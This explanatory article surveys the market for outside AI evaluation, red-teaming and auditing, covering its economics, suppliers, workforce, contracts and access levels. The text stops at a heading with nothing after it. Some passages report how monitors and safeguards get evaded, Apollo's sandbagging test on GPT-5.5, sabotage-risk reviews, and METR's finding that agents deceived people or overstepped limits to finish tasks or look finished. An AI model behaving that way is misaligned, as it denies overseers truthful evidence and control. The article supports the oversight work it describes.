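# Third-Party AI Evaluation, Red-Teaming and Compliance Services: The Market and Its Institutions

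## What third-party AI testing and auditing are

Third-party AI testing and auditing is the examination of an AI system, or of the company behind it, by an organisation that neither built the system nor is buying it. The system may be an ordinary product, such as software that sorts job applications, or a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models on which many other products run. Accountancy firms, testing laboratories, specialist start-ups, non-profit research groups and government institutes all do some of this work. The field is still small, and its terms are unsettled. In December 2026 six American companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor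 model safety’*). The word "auditor" covers several services, and what a company gets from hiring one depends on which service it chooses.

A hypothetical example helps distinguish the services. A hospital wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions after they go home from surgery, and a small software company, the vendor, sells one. The vendor rents access to a large developer's frontier model and adds its own instructions, medical documents and filters.

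### The services

Before it signs, the hospital might want any of the following from an outside firm.

| Service | What the firm examines | Criteria | What the client receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | What the model or product can do, or tends to do | The scoring rule of the test | Measurements, with the conditions of the test |
| Red-teaming | Ways to make the system fail or misbehave | A list of outcomes that should never happen | A list of failures and how to reproduce them |
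| Risk assessment | What could go wrong in a particular use, how likely it is and how bad | The client's own tolerance for harm, or a published risk framework | A ranked list of risks, with suggested controls |
| Audit | A company's claims, systems or practices | A law, a standard or the company's stated policy | A reported conclusion on whether the criteria are met |
| Certification | A product or a management system | A published standard | A formal statement that outsiders can rely on |
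| Compliance advice | The gap between the client's practice and its duties | The law or standard the client hopes to meet | Private recommendations and help in carrying them out |

The term "evaluation" causes the most confusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the leading developers, uses it for any activity that measures or characterises a model, a system or the organisation operating it. The paper reserves "verification" for confirming one specific claim, such as how much computing power a training run used, and calls either activity an assessment. But in industry, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), "evals" most often means benchmarks, which are fixed sets of inputs used to score a model. So a vendor that reports its chatbot "passed third-party evals" may mean that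 specialists probed it for a month or that it was run once through a public question set.

A red team, unlike a benchmark, adapts to what the system does. Suppose the testers get the hospital's chatbot to recommend a double dose of painkiller in 3 out of 400 conversations. The hospital now knows how to provoke the failure, but not how often patients will meet it, because the testers were trying to cause it and patients are not. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends that red-teaming be paired with other testing, and that red teams look beyond single bad answers to slower effects, such as changes in how people behave after long use.

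An audit ends in a judgement against criteria. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on AI audits, sets three conditions for calling an assessment an audit: an independent auditor, systematic use of a standard or certification, and an examination of the whole system and its risks. Most of the published work does not meet these conditions. Fewer than 5% of the studies refer to an established standard, and the review concludes that they resemble evaluations more than formal audits. This is partly understandable because over 66% of the studies are concepts or proposals, and commercial certifiers may be ahead of the literature.

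Audits of AI developers also differ in what they examine. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes governance audits (how the company manages risk and quality), security audits (how it prevents theft and unauthorised use) and model audits. A model audit can be black-box, where the tester sends inputs and reads outputs as a user would, or white-box, where the tester also studies the model's internal workings. Gray-box tests fall between the two.

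A compliance adviser may read the same documents and apply the same law as an auditor, but only the client can rely on the adviser's conclusions. A firm that designs a vendor's risk process and later audits it would be assessing its own work.

"Assurance" is the umbrella term. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) uses it for measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is, including work that developers and users do in-house. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) prefers "assurance" to "audit" because "audit" suggests a punitive inspection after something has gone wrong.

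### The parties

Accountants have long recognized three parties to this kind of work: the responsible party, the intended users and the practitioner. APESB's *Extract of Standard on Assurance Engagements ASAE 3000* (2014), an Australian text, reproduces a definition in which the practitioner gathers enough evidence to express a conclusion that raises the confidence of intended users "other than the responsible party". ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, describes the same three parties. In AI, they are usually called the auditee, the relying party and the assessor, respectively. A fourth party, the supervisor, has to check the assessor.

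In the hospital's case, the vendor is the auditee and a testing laboratory is the assessor. The hospital is a relying party, and so is anyone else who acts on the laboratory's report without repeating the tests, such as the hospital's insurer or a health regulator. The supervisor is an accreditation body, which decides whether the laboratory is competent and impartial enough to do the testing.

Either the vendor or the hospital may commission the report. The vendor may pay for it and show it to every hospital on its sales list. Or the hospital may pay, an arrangement familiar from outsourcing. ICAEW notes that when a report covers an outside supplier's operations, the client is normally the user and the supplier is the responsible party. An assessor hired by the hospital has no automatic right to see the vendor's files, so the hospital would need to write that right into the purchase contract.

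The developer of the underlying model is a second auditee. The laboratory can test how the chatbot answers patients, but those answers don't show whether the frontier developer protects its model from tampering or how it decides that a new version is safe to release. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. The hospital therefore depends on two reports, and it may see only a summary of the one about the developer because the full version would contain trade secrets and security details. Brundage and colleagues add that audit findings can become outdated within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting models and the software around them.

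### Why a market exists

The hospital cannot observe how safe a chatbot is. Suppose half of all vendors are careful and half are careless. A careful vendor's chatbot is worth £100,000 to the hospital and costs £80,000 to make and test. A careless vendor's is worth £40,000 and costs £30,000. Both kinds of vendor promise rigorous testing, so the hospital cannot tell them apart and will pay at most the average value, £70,000. At that price the careful vendor loses £10,000 on every sale and leaves the market. Once the hospital realises that only careless vendors remain, it will pay no more than £40,000. The hospital and the careful vendor therefore miss a deal that would have produced a gain of £20,000. If a check cost £5,000 and the hospital believed the result, the careful vendor could return.

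Economists call this adverse selection. Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) is the classic treatment and uses the car trade as its example. Brundage and colleagues expect the same in frontier AI, with responsible developers paying for safety work while less cautious ones make similar claims at lower cost.

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on buyers. Over repeated rounds, participants chose whether to delegate a decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Those who saw no quality information used AI too little when poor systems were rare and too much when they were common, and they learned only slowly. When the experimenters disclosed each system's accuracy but not the quality of its data, participants avoided poor systems well enough to offset a doubling of their number.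 Even with full disclosure, participants facing many poor systems delegated only about 58% of predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost around 20% compared with delegating them all.

The result supports the idea that information repairs such a market, with the major caveat that the experimenters supplied the scores. In a real market, scores come from a seller with something to gain or from a third party the buyer has to trust.

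The hospital may also be no better at judging the third party than at judging the chatbot. Economists use the term credence good for a service whose buyer often cannot tell, even afterwards, whether it was the right one or whether the seller properly delivered it. Car repair and dentistry are standard examples. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes three abuses: providing too little, providing too much, and charging for work not done. In AI testing, these would be a light test of a dangerous system, an elaborate test of a harmless one, and a bill for red-teaming that never took place. One field experiment in the review sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 recommended treatment. The result shows that trained professionals can recommend unnecessary work when they know more than the customer, though it doesn't estimate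 how AI testers behave.

In the model that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer start from, the market removes the seller's incentive to cheat if customers have similar needs, both sides commit to the deal, and either the seller is liable for solving the problem or the customer can see which service was provided (verifiability). AI testing fits these conditions poorly. Customers' needs differ widely, and verifiability is weak. Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that developers' published reports on their models often left out the methods of outside tests and sometimes did not name the testers. Customers also learn slowly from experience, because an unsafe chatbot can easily go a year without a serious accident. The comparison with car repair is also incomplete, because a car owner wants the car mended, while a vendor that pays for its own audit may be quite content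 with a superficial one.

### Why not trust the developer, or publish everything?

Self-assessment has advantages because a developer's own staff know the product and can look at anything. Brundage and colleagues object that insiders share assumptions and miss things, and that the company judging whether a model is safe enough loses money while release is delayed. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where in their account commercial pressure overrode safety under a regime of excessive self-certification.

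The proposal's best direct evidence comes from national AI institutes in Britain and the United States, which tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. This is good evidence that outsiders catch things insiders miss, but weaker evidence for a private market, because both testers were government bodies. It also matters that several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that carry out or sell assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions.

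Independent checks can still be shallow. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators of frontier models had the same access as any member of the public, so even an honest evaluator could know much less than the developer's own team. The case for outside checks therefore depends on evaluators having privileged access, which developers have been slow to give.

Publishing information about an AI system lets anyone check it and may cost less than outside testing, but some facts are not safe to publish. A detailed account of how a model might help someone build a biological weapon is itself dangerous, and describing a safeguard's weak points helps people get round it. Much of what can be published takes an expert to interpret. Sellers also choose what to reveal, and Erlei and colleagues note that AI suppliers can advertise favourable benchmarks and under-report limitations. They cite restaurant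 hygiene grades as a successful use of disclosure, because displaying the grades prominently improved kitchens and moved customers towards the cleaner ones. But those grades come from inspections, so the example supports adding disclosure to an outside check. In health care, public report cards had the more harmful side effect of leading providers to select patients by risk.

Brundage and colleagues treat disclosure as a foundation for audits. An auditor can confirm that a company's published statements are true and that it withholds only what it should. But if a developer claims only to have thought about safety before release, the hospital learns nothing from an audit that confirms it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits against outside standards as well as against companies' own statements.

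### Private testers or government testers

Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors to civil servants for outside checks on AI. These auditors could be commercial or non-profit and would work under public rules. Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists or to match the speed of the industry. They also see a danger in giving one institution so much power over AI, including the power to open politically motivated investigations. Government would still set minimum requirements for auditors, supervise them and punish negligent or misleading work. The proposal is modelled on financial auditing, which they acknowledge is an awkward precedent because private auditors signed off the accounts of Enron and Wirecard.

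Stein and colleagues argue for a larger public role in AI auditing. They compared nine auditing regimes, mostly American, and split each audit into three steps: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors. Public involvement tends to be higher where possible harm to outsiders is great, risks are poorly understood, claims are expensive to verify and the information is sensitive. They therefore want public bodies directly involved in safety-critical model tests, especially gray-box and white-box ones, and would leave governance audits, security audits and black-box tests largely to a supervised private market. They estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union might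 need hundreds of public staff. The study records who audits in each industry but does not measure whether the audits work.

The two camps disagree less than they first appear to, and much of their remaining disagreement depends on how many systems need testing. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a well-funded public institute could plausibly test all of them, which weakens the argument that government lacks the capacity. That argument still applies to the hospital's chatbot and the thousands of products like it. The worry about concentrated power does not depend on staffing. One possible compromise is for a public body to appoint private auditors, which would bring in outside expertise without letting companies choose who audits them.

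The United States is trying both government review and private auditing. According to the trade outlet PPC Land, a June 2026 executive order provides for government review of powerful models before release, with a 30-day window instead of the 90 days in an earlier draft. The December pledges add private auditors.

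## Who sells the services and how much capacity exists

Several hundred firms sell AI assurance in Britain alone, but very few organisations anywhere have examined a frontier model before its release. The six companies that made the December pledge to the White House therefore have few evaluators to choose from. A hospital buying a chatbot can choose from many more assurance firms, though few of them could say much about the frontier model behind it.

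### The suppliers

| Type | Examples | Legal form | Main income | Typical clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist frontier evaluators | METR, Transluce, SecureBio, Apollo Research, Irregular | Mostly non-profits, some companies | Donations, investment, some payments from developers and governments | Frontier developers, governments |
| Red-teaming and robustness firms | Gray Swan, Haize Labs, FAR.AI | Start-ups and non-profits | Fees, investment or grants | Frontier developers, businesses that deploy AI |
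| Accounting and certification firms | The Big Four, Schellman, BSI, UL Solutions | Partnerships and companies | Fees from the companies they assess | Companies that have to satisfy customers or regulators |
| Security software vendors | Promptfoo, which OpenAI agreed to buy in 2026 | Start-ups and large security companies | Software sales | Businesses that build AI applications |

METR is a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of the most advanced AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, none of which pays it. Nearly all its income comes from donors, including Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK AI Security Institute, plus a small contract to advise the European AI Office. METR turns down donations from employees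 of frontier developers, but it accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies it assesses, so it depends partly on their goodwill.

Transluce, another non-profit that is hard to call a seller, specialises in white-box work. In December 2026 some of its staff are due to start six weeks inside OpenAI, reviewing the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that OpenAI covers the computing and equipment and Transluce takes no fee.

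Apollo Research, a London organisation best known for testing whether models deceive their developers, is closer to an ordinary business. It evaluates models and also offers Watcher, software that monitors coding agents and blocks or flags unwanted actions (Apollo Research, *Apollo Update May 2026*, 2026). SecureBio assesses biological risks, and Irregular concentrates on cyberattacks. A few firms supply testing organisations. EquiStamp, for example, builds benchmarks to order.

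Eight organisations, all in the United States or Britain, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on shared standards. Its membership does not reliably show how many auditors exist. For example, one founder is AVERI, the institute behind *Frontier AI Auditing*. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a think tank that is "not trying to be the auditors exactly", although it plans some pilot audits.

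Gray Swan, Haize Labs and FAR.AI test defences, for instance by trying to prompt a model into breaking its safety rules. Brundage and colleagues point out that such work usually covers a single system and rarely covers the controls across a developer's whole platform, such as those for detecting someone who splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and spreads them over several accounts.

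The accounting and certification firms, including the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), have far more staff and long experience with confidential records. Schellman, an American audit firm, also certifies against AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents. BSI, the British standards body, sells a service that tests algorithms and datasets. Some frontier developers already buy conventional security audits from such firms, including SOC 2 reports, in which an accountant examines a supplier's security controls. According to Brundage and colleagues, those audits are mature, but outside checks on dangers peculiar to AI, such as theft of a model's weights, are much less developed. They suggest pairing large firms, which would supply procedures and staff, with specialists who know what to look for in a model. One lead auditor would be responsible for the whole result.

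Security vendors sell software that customers use to test their own systems. The customer gets a list of weaknesses but no outside opinion, so a company that sells AI to a hospital and shows it a clean scan is still presenting a self-assessment.

The hospital is unlikely to get help from METR or Apollo. Specialists receive more requests than they can take on, and Brundage and colleagues say that assessors choose work by how dangerous the system might be and how much they would learn from testing it. A chatbot for surgical patients ranks low on both. The hospital will probably end up with a certification firm or a commercial red team, and will have to take the underlying model largely on trust.

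### Funding and acquisitions

Apollo changed from a non-profit to a public benefit corporation, a company that can take investors but has a stated public purpose, in January 2026. Apollo Research (2026) argued that demand for its evaluations was growing quickly and that a non-profit would struggle to meet it. The venture firm 50Y led a seed round of unannounced size to pay for Apollo's product work. Philanthropy still supports the governance work and some of the research.

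To protect its mission, Apollo reserved the third seat on its board, and the sixth once the board grows that large, for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. These directors would hold only a third of the seats at either size. Investors in a monitoring product will want customers, and the most likely buyers include the developers whose models Apollo tests. Nothing suggests this has affected Apollo's findings, but METR and Transluce don't face the same pressure.

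FAR.AI, by contrast, raised money from donors. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the main supporters. The commitments, all made in 2025, pay for research and building the field as well as testing.

Promptfoo is the clearest case of a developer buying a tester. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it would acquire the company, whose software attacks a customer's AI application and reports the weaknesses it finds. OpenAI said more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies use Promptfoo. CRN's *OpenAI Bets On AI Agent Security With Promptfoo Acquisition*, using PitchBook data, reported that Promptfoo had raised about $22 million in total and was valued at about $119 million. OpenAI plans to build the software into Frontier, its platform for businesses that run AI agents, and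 to keep developing the free open-source version.

The deal does less damage to independence than buying an auditor would, because Promptfoo's customers were already testing their own systems. But if the hospital's vendor builds its chatbot on an OpenAI model and offers a clean Promptfoo scan as evidence, the model's developer now also decides which attacks the tool tries, whereas the toolmaker previously had no stake in the model. The open-source code offers real protection because anyone can read it to see what the tool checks, but a hospital's purchasing department probably won't.

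More deals of this sort are likely. SecurityWeek tracked 426 mergers and acquisitions in the security industry in 2025, and 13 of them involved AI companies, up from eight the year before. Gartner (2026), a technology research company, expects large security firms to buy many of the start-ups that protect AI applications. Testing software may then come bundled with the defences it is supposed to test.

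The market for frontier specialists is concentrated more because there are few of them than because of takeovers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors that will work inside the company: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. The same organizations often assess competing developers. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how METR examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report. Having one assessor makes the results easier to compare, but a blind spot in METR's methods would affect all four assessments.

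### Why the market estimates disagree

The UK government estimates that 524 companies operate in the country's AI assurance market, employing about 12,500 people and producing £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024. Gross value added is the value of what firms produce minus the goods and services they buy in, so it is normally smaller than their sales. The companies average about 24 workers each and £81,000 of value added per worker.

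These figures come from a market analysis that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in November 2024. They cover much more than outside testing because the government defines assurance broadly, and ministers acknowledge that third-party firms are a fairly small part of the market. The same analysis gives a figure of 161 for UK-based assurance firms. The wording suggests that the 524 include foreign companies operating in Britain, so the two numbers cover different groups of firms and can't be used to measure growth.

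The number of companies is also a poor guide to their quality. The government says the quality of what they sell is unclear, and cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

The often-quoted forecast of an £18.8 billion market by 2035 depends on Britain removing the barriers to widespread AI adoption. The market would have to grow by about 30% a year for eleven years. Wider adoption would plausibly increase demand for assurance, but it wouldn't produce more people who combine machine learning with law, governance and knowledge of standards, and British providers already have trouble finding them. The forecast is best read as what the market might be worth if adoption goes well and the supply of skilled people keeps up.

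Gartner arrives at very different totals because it measures something else. It puts worldwide spending on securing AI at $2.8 billion in 2026 and $4.8 billion in 2027. The 2026 figure consists of:

- $508 million for protecting AI applications
- $433 million for controlling how employees use AI
- $275 million for governance platforms
- $251 million for gateways, which sit between a company's systems and the models they call
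- $1,368 million for everything else

All of this is software and platforms. A red team's fee or an auditor's opinion has no obvious place in it.

The two estimates overlap very little. Gartner's growth rates imply worldwide spending of about $1.5 billion in 2025, while Britain's total for 2024 was £1.01 billion, or about $1.3 billion. If both described the same market, Britain alone would have produced nearly as much in 2024 as the whole world spent in 2025.

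Market figures based on customer spending barely capture the work that matters most for frontier safety. Transluce's pilot with OpenAI adds nothing to the total because Transluce doesn't charge for it, and the same is true of METR's assessments. A forecast that the market will double is therefore almost no help in predicting whether a frontier developer will find an auditor next year.

### The frontier workforce

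Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI. They put METR at 21 to 50 staff and Apollo at 15 to 20. Government institutes made up much of the rest. The UK AI Security Institute alone reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million of annual funding. Even if "a few hundred" means 500, Britain has 25 times as many assurance jobs (12,500) as the whole world has people doing this work full-time.

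The field these assessors come from is also small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Of the 1,100, 600 did technical work.

The main private organisations have grown since January. METR now lists 25 technical and 7 operations staff besides its leadership and policy teams, which is still within the earlier range. According to one of its 2026 job advertisements, Apollo Research has a team of about 35 in London, roughly double the January figure. In May Apollo also had three people in San Francisco, wanted at least ten there by the end of the year, and was about to open an office in Washington.

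Apollo's capacity to test models has probably grown by less than its headcount, because some of the new staff build and sell the monitoring product and others work on policy. In the same May update, Apollo wrote that evaluations had become the second priority of its scheming research, behind studying how scheming arises. It explained that tests of today's models cannot show what the next generation will do. That may well be the right choice for safety, but it leaves less staff time for developers who want their models evaluated.

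Hiring more testers would not remove every bottleneck, because access to models is also limited. Some testers now get days with a model instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), and several testers may share one connection with a cap on its use. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers get short windows and limited access because the arrangement is voluntary, so they have to stay on good terms with the companies. If Chan is right, doubling the number of testers would mostly leave more people waiting for the same limited access.

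Some tests are also becoming very expensive. A client asked EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models must find and exploit serious, unpublished flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that building it responsibly would mean buying such flaws on the exploit market for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of running the tests.

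### An illustrative capacity calculation

Under assumptions chosen for illustration, regular outside assessment of frontier developers would take 70 person-years of work a year. The example assumes that ten developers each release three models a year and that outsiders spend 12 person-months on each release, which makes 360 person-months. It also assumes that each developer has one company-wide audit a year, covering matters such as security and governance. At 48 person-months each, the audits add 480 person-months, bringing the total to 840.

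Seventy person-years is about a year's work for all of METR's listed technical and operations staff and Apollo's London and San Francisco teams as of the spring. To supply that much testing in a year, both organisations would have to stop all other work and assign everyone to it, including recruiters.

The total rises quickly as the work gets deeper.

| Scenario | Release tests | Company audits | Staff inside developers | Total person-years |
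|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30 | 40 | 0 | 70 |
| Release tests doubled to 24 person-months | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100 |
| Company audits tripled to 144 person-months | 30 | 120 | 0 | 150 |
| Both changes | 60 | 120 | 0 | 180 |
| Both changes, plus six outsiders working inside each developer all year | 60 | 120 | 60 | 240 |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which six people will spend four months inside OpenAI, a total of 24 person-months. They will cover one family of risks, whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them or their successors aligned and under control. A full assessment would also have to cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the company's own security, so 24 person-months is not an excessive figure.

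The last row follows the trend in developers' promises. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then pledged the same. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's November agreements but judges that they fall short of that pledge. If several developers kept such promises in full, they would all be looking for the same scarce people.

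Person-years also understate the number of people needed, because testers have to spend part of the year developing new methods, training recruits and writing up results. If they spend half their time on clients' assessments, the starting case requires 140 people and the last row requires 480. The larger figure is about the size of the entire workforce that Brundage and colleagues counted, including government staff.

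Short testing windows strain capacity further. Twelve person-months is about 250 working days, which four people can complete in three months. A two-week window would require 25 people, and a three-day window more than 80. Testers can prepare before the window opens and write their reports after it closes, so the peaks would be lower than this. Even so, two large releases in the same fortnight could occupy most of the private specialists. A longer window would help more than a modest increase in staff.

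Evaluators are also not interchangeable. A biologist cannot do a security auditor's job, and an assessor in London may be unable to work on a Chinese model at all, because China restricts the transfer of important data abroad and the United States has its own restrictions. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of a Chinese system before its release. If some of the ten developers are Chinese, some of the evaluation capacity has to be in China.

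Money looks like a smaller obstacle. At an assumed $400,000 per person-year for salaries, computing and overheads, the starting case costs $28 million a year and the deepest case $96 million. The lower figure is slightly less than the commitments FAR.AI secured in 2025, and about 1% of Gartner's estimate for spending on AI security software in 2026. A few tests like the one EquiStamp's client wanted would raise the cost, but ten frontier developers could still afford it.

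Automation could reduce the need for people. METR has released Hawk, its software for running evaluations on a very large scale, and AI agents can already do much of the engineering that a test requires. But testers still have to check the agents' work, because METR's risk report found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had finished. Interviewing a developer's staff and judging whether its safety case is sound still take experienced people.

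Brundage and colleagues think existing talent could probably give all frontier developers the lighter kinds of audit if universities and large professional firms joined in. They do not think third parties could immediately meet demand from every developer for the deepest kind. The calculation is consistent with this view, since the specialists could supply 70 person-years with help, but 240 would require a profession that doesn't exist yet.

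## How an outside evaluation of a frontier model is carried out

An outside evaluation of a frontier model starts with a scope and a contract. The developer then gives the evaluators access, the evaluators run their tests, and the developer checks their draft for factual errors and secrets before publication. The developer has some control at every stage. As of January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues, developers typically negotiated a separate contract with each assessor, the public rarely saw the terms, and the developer could heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Some terms have improved since then. For example, Anthropic gave up its right to veto METR's conclusions in October.

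### Scope and contract

The scope of an evaluation sets which claim the evaluators will test. The developer usually proposes it, since nobody else knows which model is coming or when, and the evaluator can negotiate or decline. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes claims about what a model can do, claims about how well its safeguards hold, and comparisons between models, which all call for different tests. To learn whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, testers should remove its safeguards and give it the tools a capable attacker would have. To learn whether the safeguards would stop that attacker, they should leave them on and try to get past them. If the scope doesn't separate these two questions, a low score may mean only that the model refused the task.

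Some engagements involve no outside testing. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download, it retrained them itself to find out whether someone could make them help with biological or cyber attacks, and asked outsiders to review the methods and results. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the big developers could have run such experiments. The review took several weeks and changed the final procedure, and OpenAI gave reasons for the recommendations it rejected. The reviewers could find flaws in the reasoning, but they had to trust that OpenAI had shown them the relevant runs.

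OpenAI also uses "expert probing." For GPT-5, it gave specialists a "helpful-only" model, trained to answer any request, however harmful, and asked them to work through biological scenarios of their own. The specialists then scored how much the model would help someone with their expertise and how much it would help a novice. The novice scores are expert estimates, which are weaker evidence than observing novices use the model.

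The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for leading developers, gives three reasons for outside assessment: it can confirm a developer's claims, add an independent method and supply extra expertise. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures and criteria. They also want auditors to look at the whole company, because a model can do damage inside the company even if it never reaches customers.

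The contract governs what evaluators may say after the evaluation. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. The excerpts allow testers to use their work for research and academic publication if the use is not commercial, if it reveals no confidential information, and if OpenAI has approved the text in writing. Confidential information includes the terms of the contract and the testers' own findings about any model that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date.

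Under that definition, if testers find a serious flaw in an early version and OpenAI launches a corrected one, the finding stays confidential unless OpenAI agrees to release it, because the public never gets the early version. In one of the excerpts, most confidentiality duties end after two years, but trade secrets remain protected for as long as they are secret.

OpenAI describes its review as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The published clause is broader because it requires written approval and lists no grounds on which OpenAI may refuse, though other clauses may narrow it. OpenAI points to reports by METR, Apollo and Irregular that came out after such a review. These are some evidence that approval isn't hard to get, but they don't show how many reports OpenAI turned down.

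Evaluators have tried to agree on minimum conditions for third-party evaluations through AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's first standard. It covers the evaluator's independence, its access, and transparency about the work, but doesn't specify how to test a model or when to call one safe. The standard is voluntary, and a developer that dislikes its conditions can look for a less demanding evaluator, so it depends on good evaluators being prepared to refuse work that doesn't meet them.

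### Access

The developer decides what the evaluators can see, and that limits what they can conclude. Besides the black-box, gray-box and white-box access described earlier, the developer can give evaluators "outside-the-box" access to information about how it built, tested and manages the model.

| Access | What evaluators get | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | "The model can do at least this" or "it fails in this way" | Whether the model hides abilities, and why it behaves as it does |
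| Gray-box | Some internal signals, such as the model's written reasoning | Some evidence of why it behaved well or badly | Whether the written reasoning is complete and honest |
| White-box | Weights and internal activity, often with the freedom to retrain | Stronger evidence about hidden abilities and about what a thief could do with the model | How the company guards and uses the model |
| Outside-the-box | Training details, internal test results, incident records, staff interviews | Whether the company keeps its promises and whether its evidence supports its claims | Anything missing from the records |

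Deeper access matters most when evaluators want to conclude that a model is safe. A black-box tester who gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent has shown that there is a problem without needing the weights. If the tester fails, the model may be safe, or a better tester might still get it to answer.

Apollo's tests of GPT-5.5, as OpenAI describes them, show what gray-box access adds. Apollo tested whether the model would sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when it understood that high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, with perfect scores on the question-and-answer versions. A black-box tester would have seen only these reassuring scores, but Apollo could also read the model's reasoning. It found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment in 52% of these samples and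 in none of the comparison samples.

An evaluator can have one of the four kinds of access without the others. Access also differs in whether the model's safeguards are on, which the four kinds don't cover. Testers of GPT-5's cyber and biological abilities got versions with and without safeguards. A black-box tester with both versions can learn more about dangerous abilities than a gray-box tester whose model keeps refusing requests.

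Outside-the-box access also varies widely. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied internal documents and written answers and let METR interview staff. METR (2026) reviewed a later report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or Anthropic's work. For that review, Anthropic provided five passages it had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Even when access of this kind is generous, the company chooses most of what the reviewers read.

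### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that show how far an audit relied on the company's word. At higher levels, auditors have deeper access, examine more of the company and take less on trust. For example, if a developer claims to monitor every AI agent working inside the company, auditors would check that claim against different evidence at each level. The levels come from the proposal, and the checks are illustrations.

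- **AAL-1:** The auditor examines a particular system and relies heavily on what the company provides. It might run sample misbehaviour past the monitor, and accept the company's statement that the monitor covers every agent.
- **AAL-2:** The auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company. It might read the monitoring logs, interview the staff who handle alerts and look up what managers did about them.
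- **AAL-3:** The auditor takes still fewer assumptions for granted and covers the relevant systems, processes and risks more fully. It might compare the logs with separate records of computer use, to find agents that the monitor missed.
- **AAL-4:** The auditor can rule out deception by the company on any matter of substance. It would have to establish that no hidden agents exist, even if managers had falsified the records to conceal them.

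The proposal treats AAL-1 as the best that existing practice had achieved and recommends it as the baseline for frontier AI. It adds that the most advanced developers should aim to reach AAL-2 soon.

Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. The monitoring example suggests why. A log can be genuine but incomplete, so the auditor needs evidence that the company could not have edited. Collecting it may require access to systems that also hold model weights, training methods and customers' data, which developers do not want to leave the company. One suggestion is to have an AI tool analyse the sensitive material and pass on only a summary, but the auditor would then have to trust the tool. Brundage and colleagues want donors, governments and developers to fund research on such problems, followed by pilots at the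 leading companies.

The access that some evaluators gained in the autumn of 2026 makes AAL-2 look much more realistic. It doesn't make AAL-4 achievable, because a company determined to deceive an auditor with employee-level access could deceive its employees too.

### Running the tests

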